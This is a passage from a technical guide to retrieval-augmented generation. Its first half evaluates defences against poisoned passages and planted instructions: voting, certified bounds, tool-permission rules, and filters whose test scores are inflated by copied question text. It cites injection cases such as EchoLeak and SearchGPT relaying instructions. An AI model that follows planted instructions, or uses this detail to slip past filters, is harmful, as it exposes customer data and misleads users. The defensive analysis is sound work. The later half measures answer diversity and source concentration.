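| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 to 3 | False answer wins |

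If every clean passage gives the right answer, voting works as long as fewer than half of the k retrieved passages are planted. Real results are rarely that uniform. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked Natural Questions, as described earlier, they found that usually fewer than three of the top five passages supported the right answer. If only one page of the manual gives the return period, a single planted passage produces a tie. The shop can protect that fact better by restricting who can write to the manual.

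Voting works directly for multiple-choice questions, but free text needs another way to combine answers. Xiang and colleagues tried two methods. One extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps the frequent ones, and has the model write a reply from those words alone. The other has the model read each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, which limits the attacker's influence.

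On short-answer questions with one planted passage in ten, these methods cut the success rate of injected instructions from 66–97 percent to 15 percent or less. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Quality fell more on biographies of a few sentences or paragraphs. Even without an attack, a small Mistral model's score dropped from 78.4 to 64.8 with the keyword method and to 71.2 with the better probability method. The methods also work poorly on questions that need facts from several passages, and voting can suppress minority views.

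### What a certified bound covers

A test with known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate which answers are possible whatever the planted passages contain. For multiple choice with m planted passages, they remove the m lowest-ranked honest passages, which the planted ones would displace, and count the votes from the rest. If the right answer leads every other answer by more than m votes, no planted text can change the result. For free text, they go through every set of keywords or sequence of tokens that the attacker could cause.

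With one planted passage in ten, the share of questions with a certified right answer was 69 to 71 percent for multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent for short-answer questions. For the remaining questions, an attack might succeed or fail. The certified share fell to zero with five planted passages in ten.

The guarantee covers only that number of planted passages. It also applies only to the tested questions, because the calculation requires the right answer and a set of passages known to be clean, which an operator doesn't have for a live question. With 100 questions per set, a result of 71 percent means the true share on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 61 to 79 percent. The shop's questions may differ from the tested ones, in which case this range may not apply.

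Other guarantees require stronger conditions. Shen and colleagues prove that their method will probably exclude every planted passage if at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the contradiction checker rarely errs. With eight honest passages out of ten, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 6.25 percent of honest pairs. Their checker was wrong about 9 percent of the time on a standard benchmark and 30 percent on a deliberately hard one, although those figures include other kinds of error. The proof also requires a large number of passages and doesn't show that ten is enough.

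A formal bound can also be too low to be useful. Cheng and colleagues give one for RAGuard, but their printed formula never guarantees more than about 3 percent accuracy with five passages. The formula also multiplies the miss rates of the separate tests, which is valid only if the tests tend to miss different passages, and a fluent false text is likely to pass both perplexity tests.

### Limiting actions after the model reads untrusted text

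Software outside the model can stop an action even if the model follows a planted instruction. It records whether untrusted text has entered the context and checks every tool call against fixed rules before running it. Kumar and Sahaym list this approach as capability-based isolation, where a capability is permission for a specific action, such as reading one order. The shop might use these rules.

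| After reading | The assistant may | The software blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy manual | Answer, and issue a label for the customer's own order | Access to other customers' orders |
| Customer email | Look up the sender's orders and draft a reply | Other orders, and links or images in the draft |
| Reviews or web forums | Recommend products and explain repairs | All order tools |

The rules must last for the rest of the conversation and apply to any notes the assistant saves. Otherwise a planted instruction could take effect at a later step that has more permissions. In RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, the calls that read each passage separately should have no tools, because a later vote can't undo an action taken there.

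A separate model without tools can read the untrusted text, but its reply also needs restrictions because it can carry planted instructions. In Tenable's demonstration, SearchGPT passed such instructions to ChatGPT in an ordinary reply. The shop could accept only an order number from the reading model and check that the order belongs to the sender.

These limits make some legitimate requests harder. If someone writes about a gift that another person bought, the assistant can't find the order and an employee has to help. The software can ask staff to approve exceptions, but people who approve many requests may stop reading them closely. The rules may also have gaps, as in EchoLeak, where an approved Microsoft service fetched the attacker's URL. Limits on actions also don't prevent false answers, so the assistant could still tell a customer that the return period is 7 days.

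### Miss rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

A filter's miss rate is the share of planted passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean passages it removes. Lowering the threshold on the suspicion score reduces misses but removes more clean passages.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means every planted passage scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

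A filter can have a perfect AUROC and still miss every planted passage. Suppose it gives two planted passages scores of 0.40 and 0.35, and three clean ones 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.50 lets both planted passages through. A threshold of 0.33 would catch both without removing a clean passage, but an operator who doesn't know which passages are planted has no easy way to find that value.

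### How the wording of planted text inflates test results

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question in front of every false text. A filter can therefore score well by detecting the question, even if it can't detect false content. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences to see how common this was. Eight verifiably used planted text that contained the target question word for word. Another five used text with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or a repeated fragment. Two used text without the question, and the published material wasn't enough to classify the other six.

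Twelve of the 21 evaluations reported no false-positive rate at the deployment threshold. These include the evaluations of TrustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, FilterRAG and the system by Kumar and colleagues, which has the same first author as the survey. Only one evaluation reported a ranking measure such as AUROC.

Kumar and Sahaym took PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions and deleted only the copied question. The retriever still returned 93 percent of them for their target questions. RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 0.191 to 0.763. The table gives results for several methods, in percent. The last row is a simple check for the question's wording, which Kumar and Sahaym included for comparison.

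| Method | Missed, with question | Clean removed | Missed, without question | Clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1 | 6.5 | 76.3 | 6.1 |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0.0 | 14.9 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| Perplexity | 100.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| Contradiction graph | 93.5 | 45.8 | 86.6 | 38.8 |
| Check for the question | 0.0 | 2.5 | 88.2 | 2.3 |

The simple check beat RAGuard on both measures while the question was present. TrustRAG's clustering depended little on the question because it detects passages that resemble each other, and the attack still planted five passages per question. The contradiction graph did badly partly because about half of the ten passages were planted, far above the one-fifth its guarantee allows.

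TrustRAG's low miss rate also doesn't show how often the defence leaves the model with no passages. When Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five passages, the clustering stage removed all of them for 84 of 100 questions. Few clean passages were lost, because nearly all of those removed were planted.

Length also distinguished planted passages from clean ones in a medical corpus, where the planted passages were much shorter. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with shuffled words from clean documents. The padding raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering from 0 to 82.7 percent. A filter they had trained still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6 percent of the planted passages, because it had learned to score longer passages as safer. Moving its threshold to allow 5 percent false positives would have cut the miss rate to 32.1 percent.

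Changing a filter's threshold doesn't always fix it. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question and also matched the length, their filter's AUROC on the medical corpus fell to 0.503, close to chance. On Natural Questions, the filter let through 97.7 percent of planted passages when the attacker adapted their wording to it. Kumar and Sahaym therefore don't recommend the filter as a defence.

The test with shuffled words also led Kumar and Sahaym to withdraw one of their own conclusions. Padding with ordinary medical sentences had made perplexity filters much worse, which seemed to show that the filters relied on length. But the filters caught everything again when the padding was shuffled words of the same length. The medical sentences had weakened the filters because their fluency lowered the average perplexity, not because they added length.

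Their study has several limits. They took only the Natural Questions passages from the original attack and generated the rest from published templates. They rebuilt seven of the defences and ran the original code as well for only two of these. RAGuard's results come from a rebuilt version. Each test used 40 questions, one retriever, no reranker and a corpus of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, while comparable studies often use millions. In a larger corpus, fewer planted passages would be retrieved without the copied question. Their measures of question wording and length predicted which corpora would make filters look good, but gave the wrong direction in 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence.

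These limits leave the exact miss rates uncertain, especially for larger systems, but the main comparison is still strong evidence that RAGuard relied on the copied question, because nothing else in the planted passages changed.

### What happens when planted passages are rare

Test sets usually contain many planted passages, but a working system may retrieve very few planted ones. Suppose the shop's system retrieves 100,000 passages in a month, 10 of them planted. Suppose also that a filter removes 5 percent of clean passages and has one of RAGuard's two miss rates.

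| | Miss rate 0.191 | Miss rate 0.763 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages caught | about 8 | about 2 |
| Clean passages removed | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Removals for each planted passage caught | about 620 | about 2,110 |

The 5 percent false-positive rate is a simplification, since RAGuard's measured rates were 6.5 and 6.1 percent. At exactly 5 percent, its miss rates would have been 0.216 and 0.796, and the filter would still have caught about 8 and 2 passages.

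Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule: remove a passage if the probability that it is planted is at least 1 / (1 + r), where r is the harm from missing a planted passage divided by the harm from losing a clean one. On average, the removals in the first column are worthwhile only if r is about 620 or more. It may be that high if a planted passage could expose customer data, but probably isn't if the passage could only make the system recommend the wrong laptop bag.

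Losing a clean passage often does little harm, because another passage contains the same fact. But if the errors are independent, about 23 percent of questions with five retrieved passages will lose at least one clean passage, so the filter should log each removal and fetch a replacement. Staff can't review 5,000 removals to find eight attacks, so the shop needs either a much lower false-positive rate or a filter that runs only on sources outsiders can write to. If all 10 planted passages were among 2,000 retrieved reviews, filtering only reviews would remove about 100 clean passages and still catch eight planted ones.

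### A checklist for judging a defence

- Identify the exact system and version, since different defences share names such as RAGuard. Find out whether it is meant to stop false answers, refusals, unwanted actions or several of these.
- Read the planted text used in the test. Count how often it contains the target question, and compare its length with that of the clean passages.
- Repeat the test without the copied question and with matched lengths. If padding is necessary, try both ordinary sentences and shuffled words.
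- Ask for the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold that the operator will use. Compare competing filters at the same false-positive rate.
- Measure false positives on enough of the operator's own passages. No false removals among 200 clean passages is still compatible with a rate of about 1.5 percent, or 1,500 removals in 100,000.
- Vary the number of planted passages from one to more than half of the top-k. A method that detects groups may miss one passage, and a voting method fails when planted votes outnumber honest ones.
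- Let the attacker adapt to the defence, then confirm that the changed passage still gets retrieved and still contains the false claim or instruction.
- For a certified bound, check how many planted passages it allows, what share of questions it covers, and how many of the operator's questions have several independent sources.
- Test without an attack as well. Include questions that only one passage answers and questions that several honest passages answer in similar words, and count how often the filter leaves the model with nothing to read.
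- Measure the added time and cost on the full system, including the reranker and any extra model calls.

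## Measuring how varied the answers are, with and without retrieval

Filters and voting protect answers partly by discarding passages that disagree with the others, which can also make the answers more alike. To judge this effect, an operator needs to measure how varied the answers are and how much of the variety comes from retrieval.

A measure that detects one kind of repetition can miss another. The examples below come from the shop, where many customers ask which laptop to buy.

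| What repeats | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Answers open with the same sentence | Self-BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences the answers share |
| Claims | Answers all say that battery life matters most | Effective number of claims |
| Named entities | Answers recommend the same two brands | Effective number of names, or the share of a list of valid names that appears |
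| Cited sources | Answers cite the same review site | Effective number of sites |
| Topics | No answer mentions repairs or second-hand laptops | Share of answers that mention each topic |

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found more than 40 measures of diversity, under more than 60 names, in 167 papers.

Averaging the cosine similarity between embeddings of whole answers is a popular shortcut, but it works poorly for claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, give the example of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added, which have a similarity of 0.94 even though they contradict each other.

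Answers to the same prompt also resemble each other just because they share a subject and a format. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, and it treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They found that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs were above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. The original study's pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the raw figures suggest.

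### When answers should agree

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types according to what should vary between answers. If a question has one correct answer, nothing needs to vary except the wording. For example, every customer who asks about the return period should be told "30 days". A mathematical problem has one solution but often several ways to reach it. Requests for advice should produce different views, and creative writing should differ in plot or setting as well as vocabulary.

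They also had 11 people judge whether 105 pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. A vocabulary measure correlated with the majority's judgement at 0.63, and embeddings at 0.78. Language models that were told which kind of difference mattered for each type of request reached 0.90 to 0.94. The study was small and used only GPT-4o's answers, but it supports sorting questions by type before measuring how varied the answers are.

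Without that sorting, a tester may mistake unreliability for variety. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked Google's AI Overviews whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The answer was no, then yes five minutes later. Across five AI search systems, 9 to 27 percent of answers to such questions switched between yes, no and mixed within five minutes, even with randomness set to its minimum where the system allowed it.

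For open questions, only valid answers should count towards variety. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) therefore compare a model's answers with a reference list. When they asked models 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. When they asked for someone new each time, the models produced more names, but some gave many invalid ones.

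### The effective number of claims

Claims have no ready-made reference list, so Wright and colleagues borrowed a measure that ecologists use for species. After sorting the claims into groups with the same meaning, they calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, and exp raises e to that power. The result is the number of equally common groups that would be as varied as the observed set.

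Suppose the shop's answers contain four different claims, each making up 25 percent. The entropy is 4 × 0.25 × ln 4 = 1.386, so D is e to the power 1.386, or 4. If one claim makes up 85 percent and the other three 5 percent each, the entropy is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150 = 0.588, and D is about 1.8. The answers still contain four claims, but they are only about as varied as if they contained two equally common ones. A system with a D of 20 is twice as varied as one with a D of 10, but doubling the entropy doesn't mean the answers are twice as varied.

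Hill-Shannon diversity is one of a family of measures called Hill numbers. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) credits them to the ecologist Mark Hill, who introduced them in 1973. Each measure has an order, which sets how much weight rare items get. Order 0 counts the different claims and gives 4 in both examples. Order 2, which is 1 / Σ pᵢ², gives 1.4 for the uneven one. Hill-Shannon diversity has order 1, so its value for the uneven example falls between these two.

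The same D can describe quite different sets of answers. Two claims with shares of 72 and 28 percent also give about 1.8. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, even though 85.1 percent compared time to a river and the rest were spread over many minor ideas. A tester should therefore report the share of the most common claim alongside D.

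### Comparing samples at equal coverage

D also depends on how many claims the tester collects, because a larger sample contains more of the rare ones. Collecting the same number from each system doesn't solve this. The claims below are invented.

| | Retrieval off | Retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| Claims collected (n) | 100 | 100 |
| Groups seen once (f₁) | 10 | 40 |
| Groups seen twice (f₂) | 5 | 10 |
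| Estimated coverage | 90% | 60% |

Coverage is the chance that the next claim belongs to a group already in the sample. Wright and colleagues estimate it as

coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

The sample taken with retrieval off is nearly complete, so further answers would add little. About 40 percent of further claims would be new with retrieval on, which means that sample's coverage is about 60 percent. Comparing the two values of D at 100 claims each would therefore understate the variety that retrieval adds. Before comparing them, the tester should randomly discard claims from the retrieval-off sample until its coverage also falls to 60 percent, a method ecologists call rarefaction.

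Counting the different claims is especially unreliable, because the total depends on rare claims that the sample may have missed. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) shows that a sample can give good estimates of Hill numbers with an order close to 2, but that estimating the number of species requires extrapolating beyond the sample.

### What retrieval added across 27 models

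Wright and colleagues tested 27 models released between 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They put each topic into 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about [topic]", and ran every request with and without retrieval, which produced 1.7 million responses. They used Llama 3.1 70B to split the responses into 70 million claims, and a smaller model to group claims that implied each other.

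With retrieval, each model received up to 1,000 tokens of text from the top 20 Google results on the topic. The researchers also extracted claims directly from the top 40 results, as a baseline for what someone could find by reading the pages. These are the average effective numbers of claims per topic, calculated from their statistical model.

| Source of the claims | Effective claims | Difference from closed-book |
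|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answers | about 940 | |
| Answers with retrieval | about 1,596 | +657 |
| Web pages from search | about 3,111 | +2,171 |

Retrieval raised variety by 70 percent. Turning it off would remove 657 of 1,596 effective claims:

656.5 / (939.9 + 656.5) = 0.41

So turning retrieval off would reduce variety by about 41 percent in this set-up, which is one drawback to consider when deciding whether to do so. The closed-book average has a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 224 claims, and the ends of that interval give a loss of 36 to 48 percent.

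GPT-5, the best model tested, averaged 2,621 effective claims, compared with 3,110 for search. That makes search 18.7 percent more varied, and the true gap is probably larger because the search samples often had lower coverage than the models'. But later models may have reduced or closed the gap, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and variety had been rising with newer versions in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5's answers contained more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o's.

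Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Small models averaged 219 more effective claims than medium-sized ones, and large models averaged 186 fewer than medium-sized ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so concentrate on the same claims. But their method doesn't check whether claims are true, so errors could account for some of the extra variety in small models' answers. The same problem affects any test of retrieval, because a planted false claim also makes the answers more varied.

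The retrieval figure may be higher than an ordinary system would achieve. Wright and colleagues shuffled the ranks of all paragraphs with above-average similarity to the request, so that the models would see different text from one request to the next. An ordinary retriever keeps its ranking, so its passages vary less. The comparison with search, however, is biased against retrieval, because the models could draw on only 20 of the 40 pages in the baseline.

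Grouping errors also affect the totals. About 14 percent of the ungrouped claims the researchers checked belonged in an existing group, and leaving them out of it inflates the number of different claims. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the totals if these errors are about equally common in each condition.

When Wright and colleagues measured the same responses by average cosine similarity instead, the difference in variety between retrieval and closed-book answers disappeared.

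### An uneven gain by country

Of the 155 topics, 125 concerned people and events from 12 countries. Retrieval added more variety for general topics and those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics about the other countries. The researchers searched from the US, so they may have missed sources from elsewhere.

To check this explanation, they compared the variety of each country's search results with the gain from retrieval. Countries with more varied results tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.73. That figure rests on only 13 points (the 12 countries and the general topics), so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Even so, it suggests that an operator can't expect varied answers from a narrow corpus. The gain could shrink further if the sources filled up with models' earlier writing.

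Closed-book answers had a different bias. For five of eight countries, their claims reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was not true for any of the eight. A test that covers only American or general subjects would miss both problems.

### Why other comparisons give different results

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues compared AI search with ordinary Google results and found a much smaller difference than Wright and colleagues did. They identified the main concepts for each of 4,706 queries and counted how many appeared in a single answer. The AI systems covered 71 to 78 percent of the concepts on average, and the first ten Google results covered 78 percent. The two findings are compatible, because a single answer can cover the main points of a subject even if a hundred such answers add little to each other.

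Retrieval did help with recent events. On trending queries, a version of GPT-4o that always searched covered 72 percent of the concepts, while one that decided whether to search covered 51 percent. When asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton died, the second version answered that he was alive. Ordinary search did best on ambiguous queries, probably because a list of results can include several interpretations.

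Answers can vary more in their claims without varying more in the names they mention. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand recommendations, found that models favoured popular brands as strongly with web search on as with it off. A team that measured only claims could miss this.

Whether language models cite a narrower range of sources than search engines return depends on the measure and the language of the question. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked four language models and three search engines about 1,901 news events. They calculated the effective number of news outlets as 1 / C, where C is the average chance that an outlet drawn from one response matches an outlet drawn from another. If the chance is 1 in 50, the responses overlap as much as if they all drew evenly on the same 50 outlets. For English questions about events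 in a single country, every model used a narrower set of outlets than the search engines did. For questions in the local language, Grok used a wider set than the search engines, while GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity used a narrower one.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search spread its citations slightly more evenly than traditional search. It measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when all sites appear equally often and approaches 1 when a few dominate. But the index measures only evenness, so a system that cites two sites equally often also scores 0. The study also found that 82 percent of Grok's responses and 38 percent of Gemini's cited no website.

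Several studies have found that models' answers are less varied than people's, but the size of the gap is uncertain. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about 8 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this figure would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, and it would be 1 if they had nothing in common. They also point out that the study collected no human answers for comparison. When they tried to collect some, they suspected that language models had written most of them.

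### Which topics disappear

An effective number doesn't show what is missing. Two systems could each have a D of 10 and share no claims. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, address this by measuring topic saliency, how often answers mention each topic. They study generative monoculture, the tendency of models to produce a narrower range of output than their training data contains.

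The researchers asked 29 model versions for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change, wording the question 64 ways and running each wording 50 times per model. A language model extracted keywords from the 92,800 answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand. They then compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with post-trained versions, which are trained further to act as assistants.

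Post-training made answers mention renewable energy more often and political or economic change less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for the smaller base models. For example, if a base model mentioned the topic in 20 percent of answers (odds of 1 to 4), odds 45 times higher would be about 11 to 1, or 92 percent of answers.

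The same thing happened with answers about poverty and homelessness. Post-training made universal basic income and worker retraining more common in the answers, and landlord reform and pension reform less common. Counting claims would have shown that variety fell in both cases, but not that measures aimed at economic and political structures had largely disappeared.

The prompts probably exaggerated the effect. The phrase "in a sentence" leaves little room for a second or third topic, and the word "best" encourages a conventional choice. The favoured topics also differ between models. Post-training made nuclear energy less common in the open models, but the leading commercial models mentioned it much more often.

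Peter and colleagues did not test retrieval, so their results don't show whether it would bring the missing topics back. An operator can find out by measuring the share of answers that mention each topic, once with retrieval on and once with it off.

### A procedure for one's own system

1. Take real questions from the logs and separate those with one right answer from those that should produce varied answers. For the first kind, measure accuracy and consistency. The remaining steps apply to the second kind.
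2. Use many questions. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 answers to 200 prompts from three AI search systems. Differences between prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the answers were, while topic, system and country together accounted for less than 5 percent. Prompts written by the researchers gave more stable answers than prompts from existing collections, so invented questions may understate the variety.
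3. Run each question repeatedly with retrieval on and off. Keep the model, randomness setting and length limit the same, because longer answers contain more claims. Leave the retriever's normal ranking in place. In the closed-book runs, remove any instruction to answer only from the supplied passages.
4. Split the answers into claims and group those with the same meaning. Have two people check a sample without knowing which answers used retrieval. Mark false and outdated claims, and calculate D both with and without them.
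5. For each question, reduce the samples to equal coverage and calculate D. Repeat the random reduction many times and average the results. Record the share of the most common claim as well.
6. Do the same for names and cited sites, and list the topics that appear much more often in one condition than in the other.
7. Calculate the uncertainty by bootstrapping over questions. With 60 questions, draw 60 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average difference. After 2,000 such draws, the middle 95 percent of the results give the interval.
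8. If possible, extract claims from the documents themselves too. If the documents are varied but the answers are not, the variety is being lost during retrieval or writing.

The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to know. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tried to identify the item that a system most often lists first. Eight runs were almost always enough when that item led the second by at least 40 percentage points. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs did so about 60 percent of the time. In close cases, the tester should report how often each item comes first instead of naming a winner.

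Suppose the shop follows this procedure with 60 questions about which laptop to buy, and runs each question 20 times with retrieval and 20 times without. These results are invented.

| Measure | Retrieval off | Retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of claims | 42 | 61 |
| Effective number of brands recommended | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Share of recommendations for the most common brand | 38% | 61% |
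| Claims that staff judged false or outdated | 14% | 5% |
| Answers that mention repairs | 22% | 4% |

Retrieval makes the claims more varied and more accurate, but the answers give more details about fewer brands. Reporting only the first row would make retrieval look like a clear gain in variety. The shop should look at the questions where a brand or any mention of repairs disappeared from the answers, and check whether the retrieved passages left it out or the model didn't use it.

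## How retrieved text makes answers repeat and narrow

If a brand disappears from the shop's answers when retrieval is on, the cause may be the search, the documents or the way the model uses them. The search may return the same few passages to every customer, and some of those may be duplicates. Language models, including the one that is answering, may also have written a growing share of the pages.

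### The same passages for similar questions

A retriever that searches a fixed set of documents returns the same passages every time it is given the same question, and usually returns them for a slightly different wording too. In the first worked example, the question's embedding was (4, 3, 0), and passages A, B and C had similarities of 0.96, 0.74 and 0.36. Another customer's wording might have the embedding (4, 3, 1). The similarities become 0.94, 0.80 and 0.51, but the order stays the same, so with k = 2 the model again receives A and B. If 1,000 customers ask which laptop to buy, all 1,000 answers may be based on the same five reviews.

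Copies reduce the variety further. Suppose a manufacturer's announcement appears, lightly edited, on four websites, and the retriever returns all four along with one independent test. The five passages amount to only two texts, with shares of 80 and 20 percent. They are about as varied as 1.65 equally common texts, by the formula for the effective number of claims. The retriever scores each passage separately, so it doesn't penalize copies of passages it has already picked.

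The model can also narrow the answers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave models ten references per question and counted how many references and how many answers named each product, person or place. Answers generally named an item more often than the references did, but the number of answers levelled off once about five references named it. An item named in five references therefore appeared in about as many answers as one named in all ten.

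### A few sites supply many of the citations

On the web, a search engine makes the first selection. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. About 9 percent of the citations led to news outlets, and the table covers only those citations.

| Provider | Share of news citations going to its top 20 outlets | Gini index | Different news outlets cited |
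|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 0.83 | 707 |
| Google | 31.9% | 0.69 | 881 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 0.77 | 1,430 |

Reuters alone received 22.8 percent of OpenAI's news citations. Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google, even though its top 20 outlets receive a smaller share of citations, because it also cites many outlets only once or twice. These outlets add variety but make the distribution less even, so an operator should report the share of the top sites along with the index.

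A model that cites a narrow range of outlets can still cite good ones. OpenAI's models had the most concentrated news citations, but also the largest share (96.2 percent) from outlets that independent ratings classed as high quality.

Audits from 2026 found that citations were also concentrated among relatively few sites for topics other than news. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8 percent of all citations, and the Gini index was 0.68. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked questions about markets such as consumer electronics and telecommunications from January to March 2026. Its average Gini index ranged from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google AI Mode.

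These figures don't show that AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, the large comparison discussed in the previous section, found AI search slightly less concentrated. But the AI systems gave readers fewer pages to choose from, citing an average of 4.3 per response, while Google and Bing returned 10.3.

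Different products also draw on different sites. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) summarizes a comparison of Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries, which found an average source overlap below 0.2. Overlap is the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across the two lists, so two lists of ten that share three sources have an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18. Someone who asks two products the same question will probably see a wider range of sources than someone who asks one product twice.

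### Whether search ranks AI-written text higher

In 2024 Dai and others reported that embedding retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this source bias, according to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026). Later tests show that the preference depends on the retriever's training.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contain human passages and AI-written versions of them. Their score is the human share of the top five results minus the AI share, with higher ranks given more weight. It ranges from −1, when all five are AI-written, to +1, when all five are human-written.

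Five of the retrievers were trained on large sets of questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. All five scored below zero on every collection, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. One, BCE, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 collections, while another, GTE, favoured AI text on 13.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of the other retrievers on MS MARCO's relevance labels, and all three shifted towards AI text. On MS MARCO, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012. Passages labelled relevant tend to have more predictable wording than the rest, and so does AI text, so a retriever can learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) also attributes the bias to predictable wording. But across 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages,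 the correlation between a passage's perplexity and its score was only −0.02 to −0.03, so perplexity alone explains very little of the ranking.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found the opposite tendency in keyword search. BM25 and similar methods tended to rank human-written documents higher when people had written the queries, but this tendency weakened or reversed when a language model had written the queries. Because agents choose their own search terms, switching them to keyword search may not favour human writing.

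### When AI-written pages fill the pool

AI search already cites many AI-written pages, but the share depends heavily on the questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos classified about 16 percent of the cited pages they could read as AI-written, ranging from 7.3 percent for ChatGPT to 27.8 percent for Copilot. Druck and Smith found 42.7 percent for ChatGPT in June 2026. Druck and Smith's questions mostly ask for the best product, place or person, and companies have a reason to publish many pages on those topics. They also counted pages that mix human and AI writing, while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out uncertain cases.

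The 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9 percent of the AI-written pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos found. The rest came from less cited sites, so a search that includes more of these sites may bring in more AI-written text.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, ran an early simulation of AI-written text accumulating in a corpus. They had five language models answer 200 questions from each of four sets, added the answers to the corpus, and repeated this for ten rounds. In the first round, AI-written text already filled 81 to 86 percent of the top five results with an embedding retriever called BGE, and 20 to 58 percent with BM25. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50 results on every set. If each model added one text per question in every round, there were by then about 50 AI texts for each question, enough to fill all 50 places. Volume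 may therefore explain much of the final result, though not the first-round difference between BGE and BM25.

The share of questions with a right answer in the top five passages fell by about a fifth between the first round and the last, but the models answered as many questions correctly as before. By the tenth round, the passages almost always contained the right answer for questions the models got right and almost never did for questions they got wrong. Fewer than 1 percent of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next, so accuracy was stable partly because the models kept getting the same questions wrong.

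Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested the effect with newer models and real web pages. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each from Google. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, wrote 20 new articles per question by combining those pages, as a content farm might. The researchers added one article per question in each round. In the table, all figures are percentages, and "LLM" means that a language model, rather than BM25, ranked the pages.

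| AI-written share of the pool | AI-written share of top ten, BM25 | AI-written share of top ten, LLM | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, LLM |
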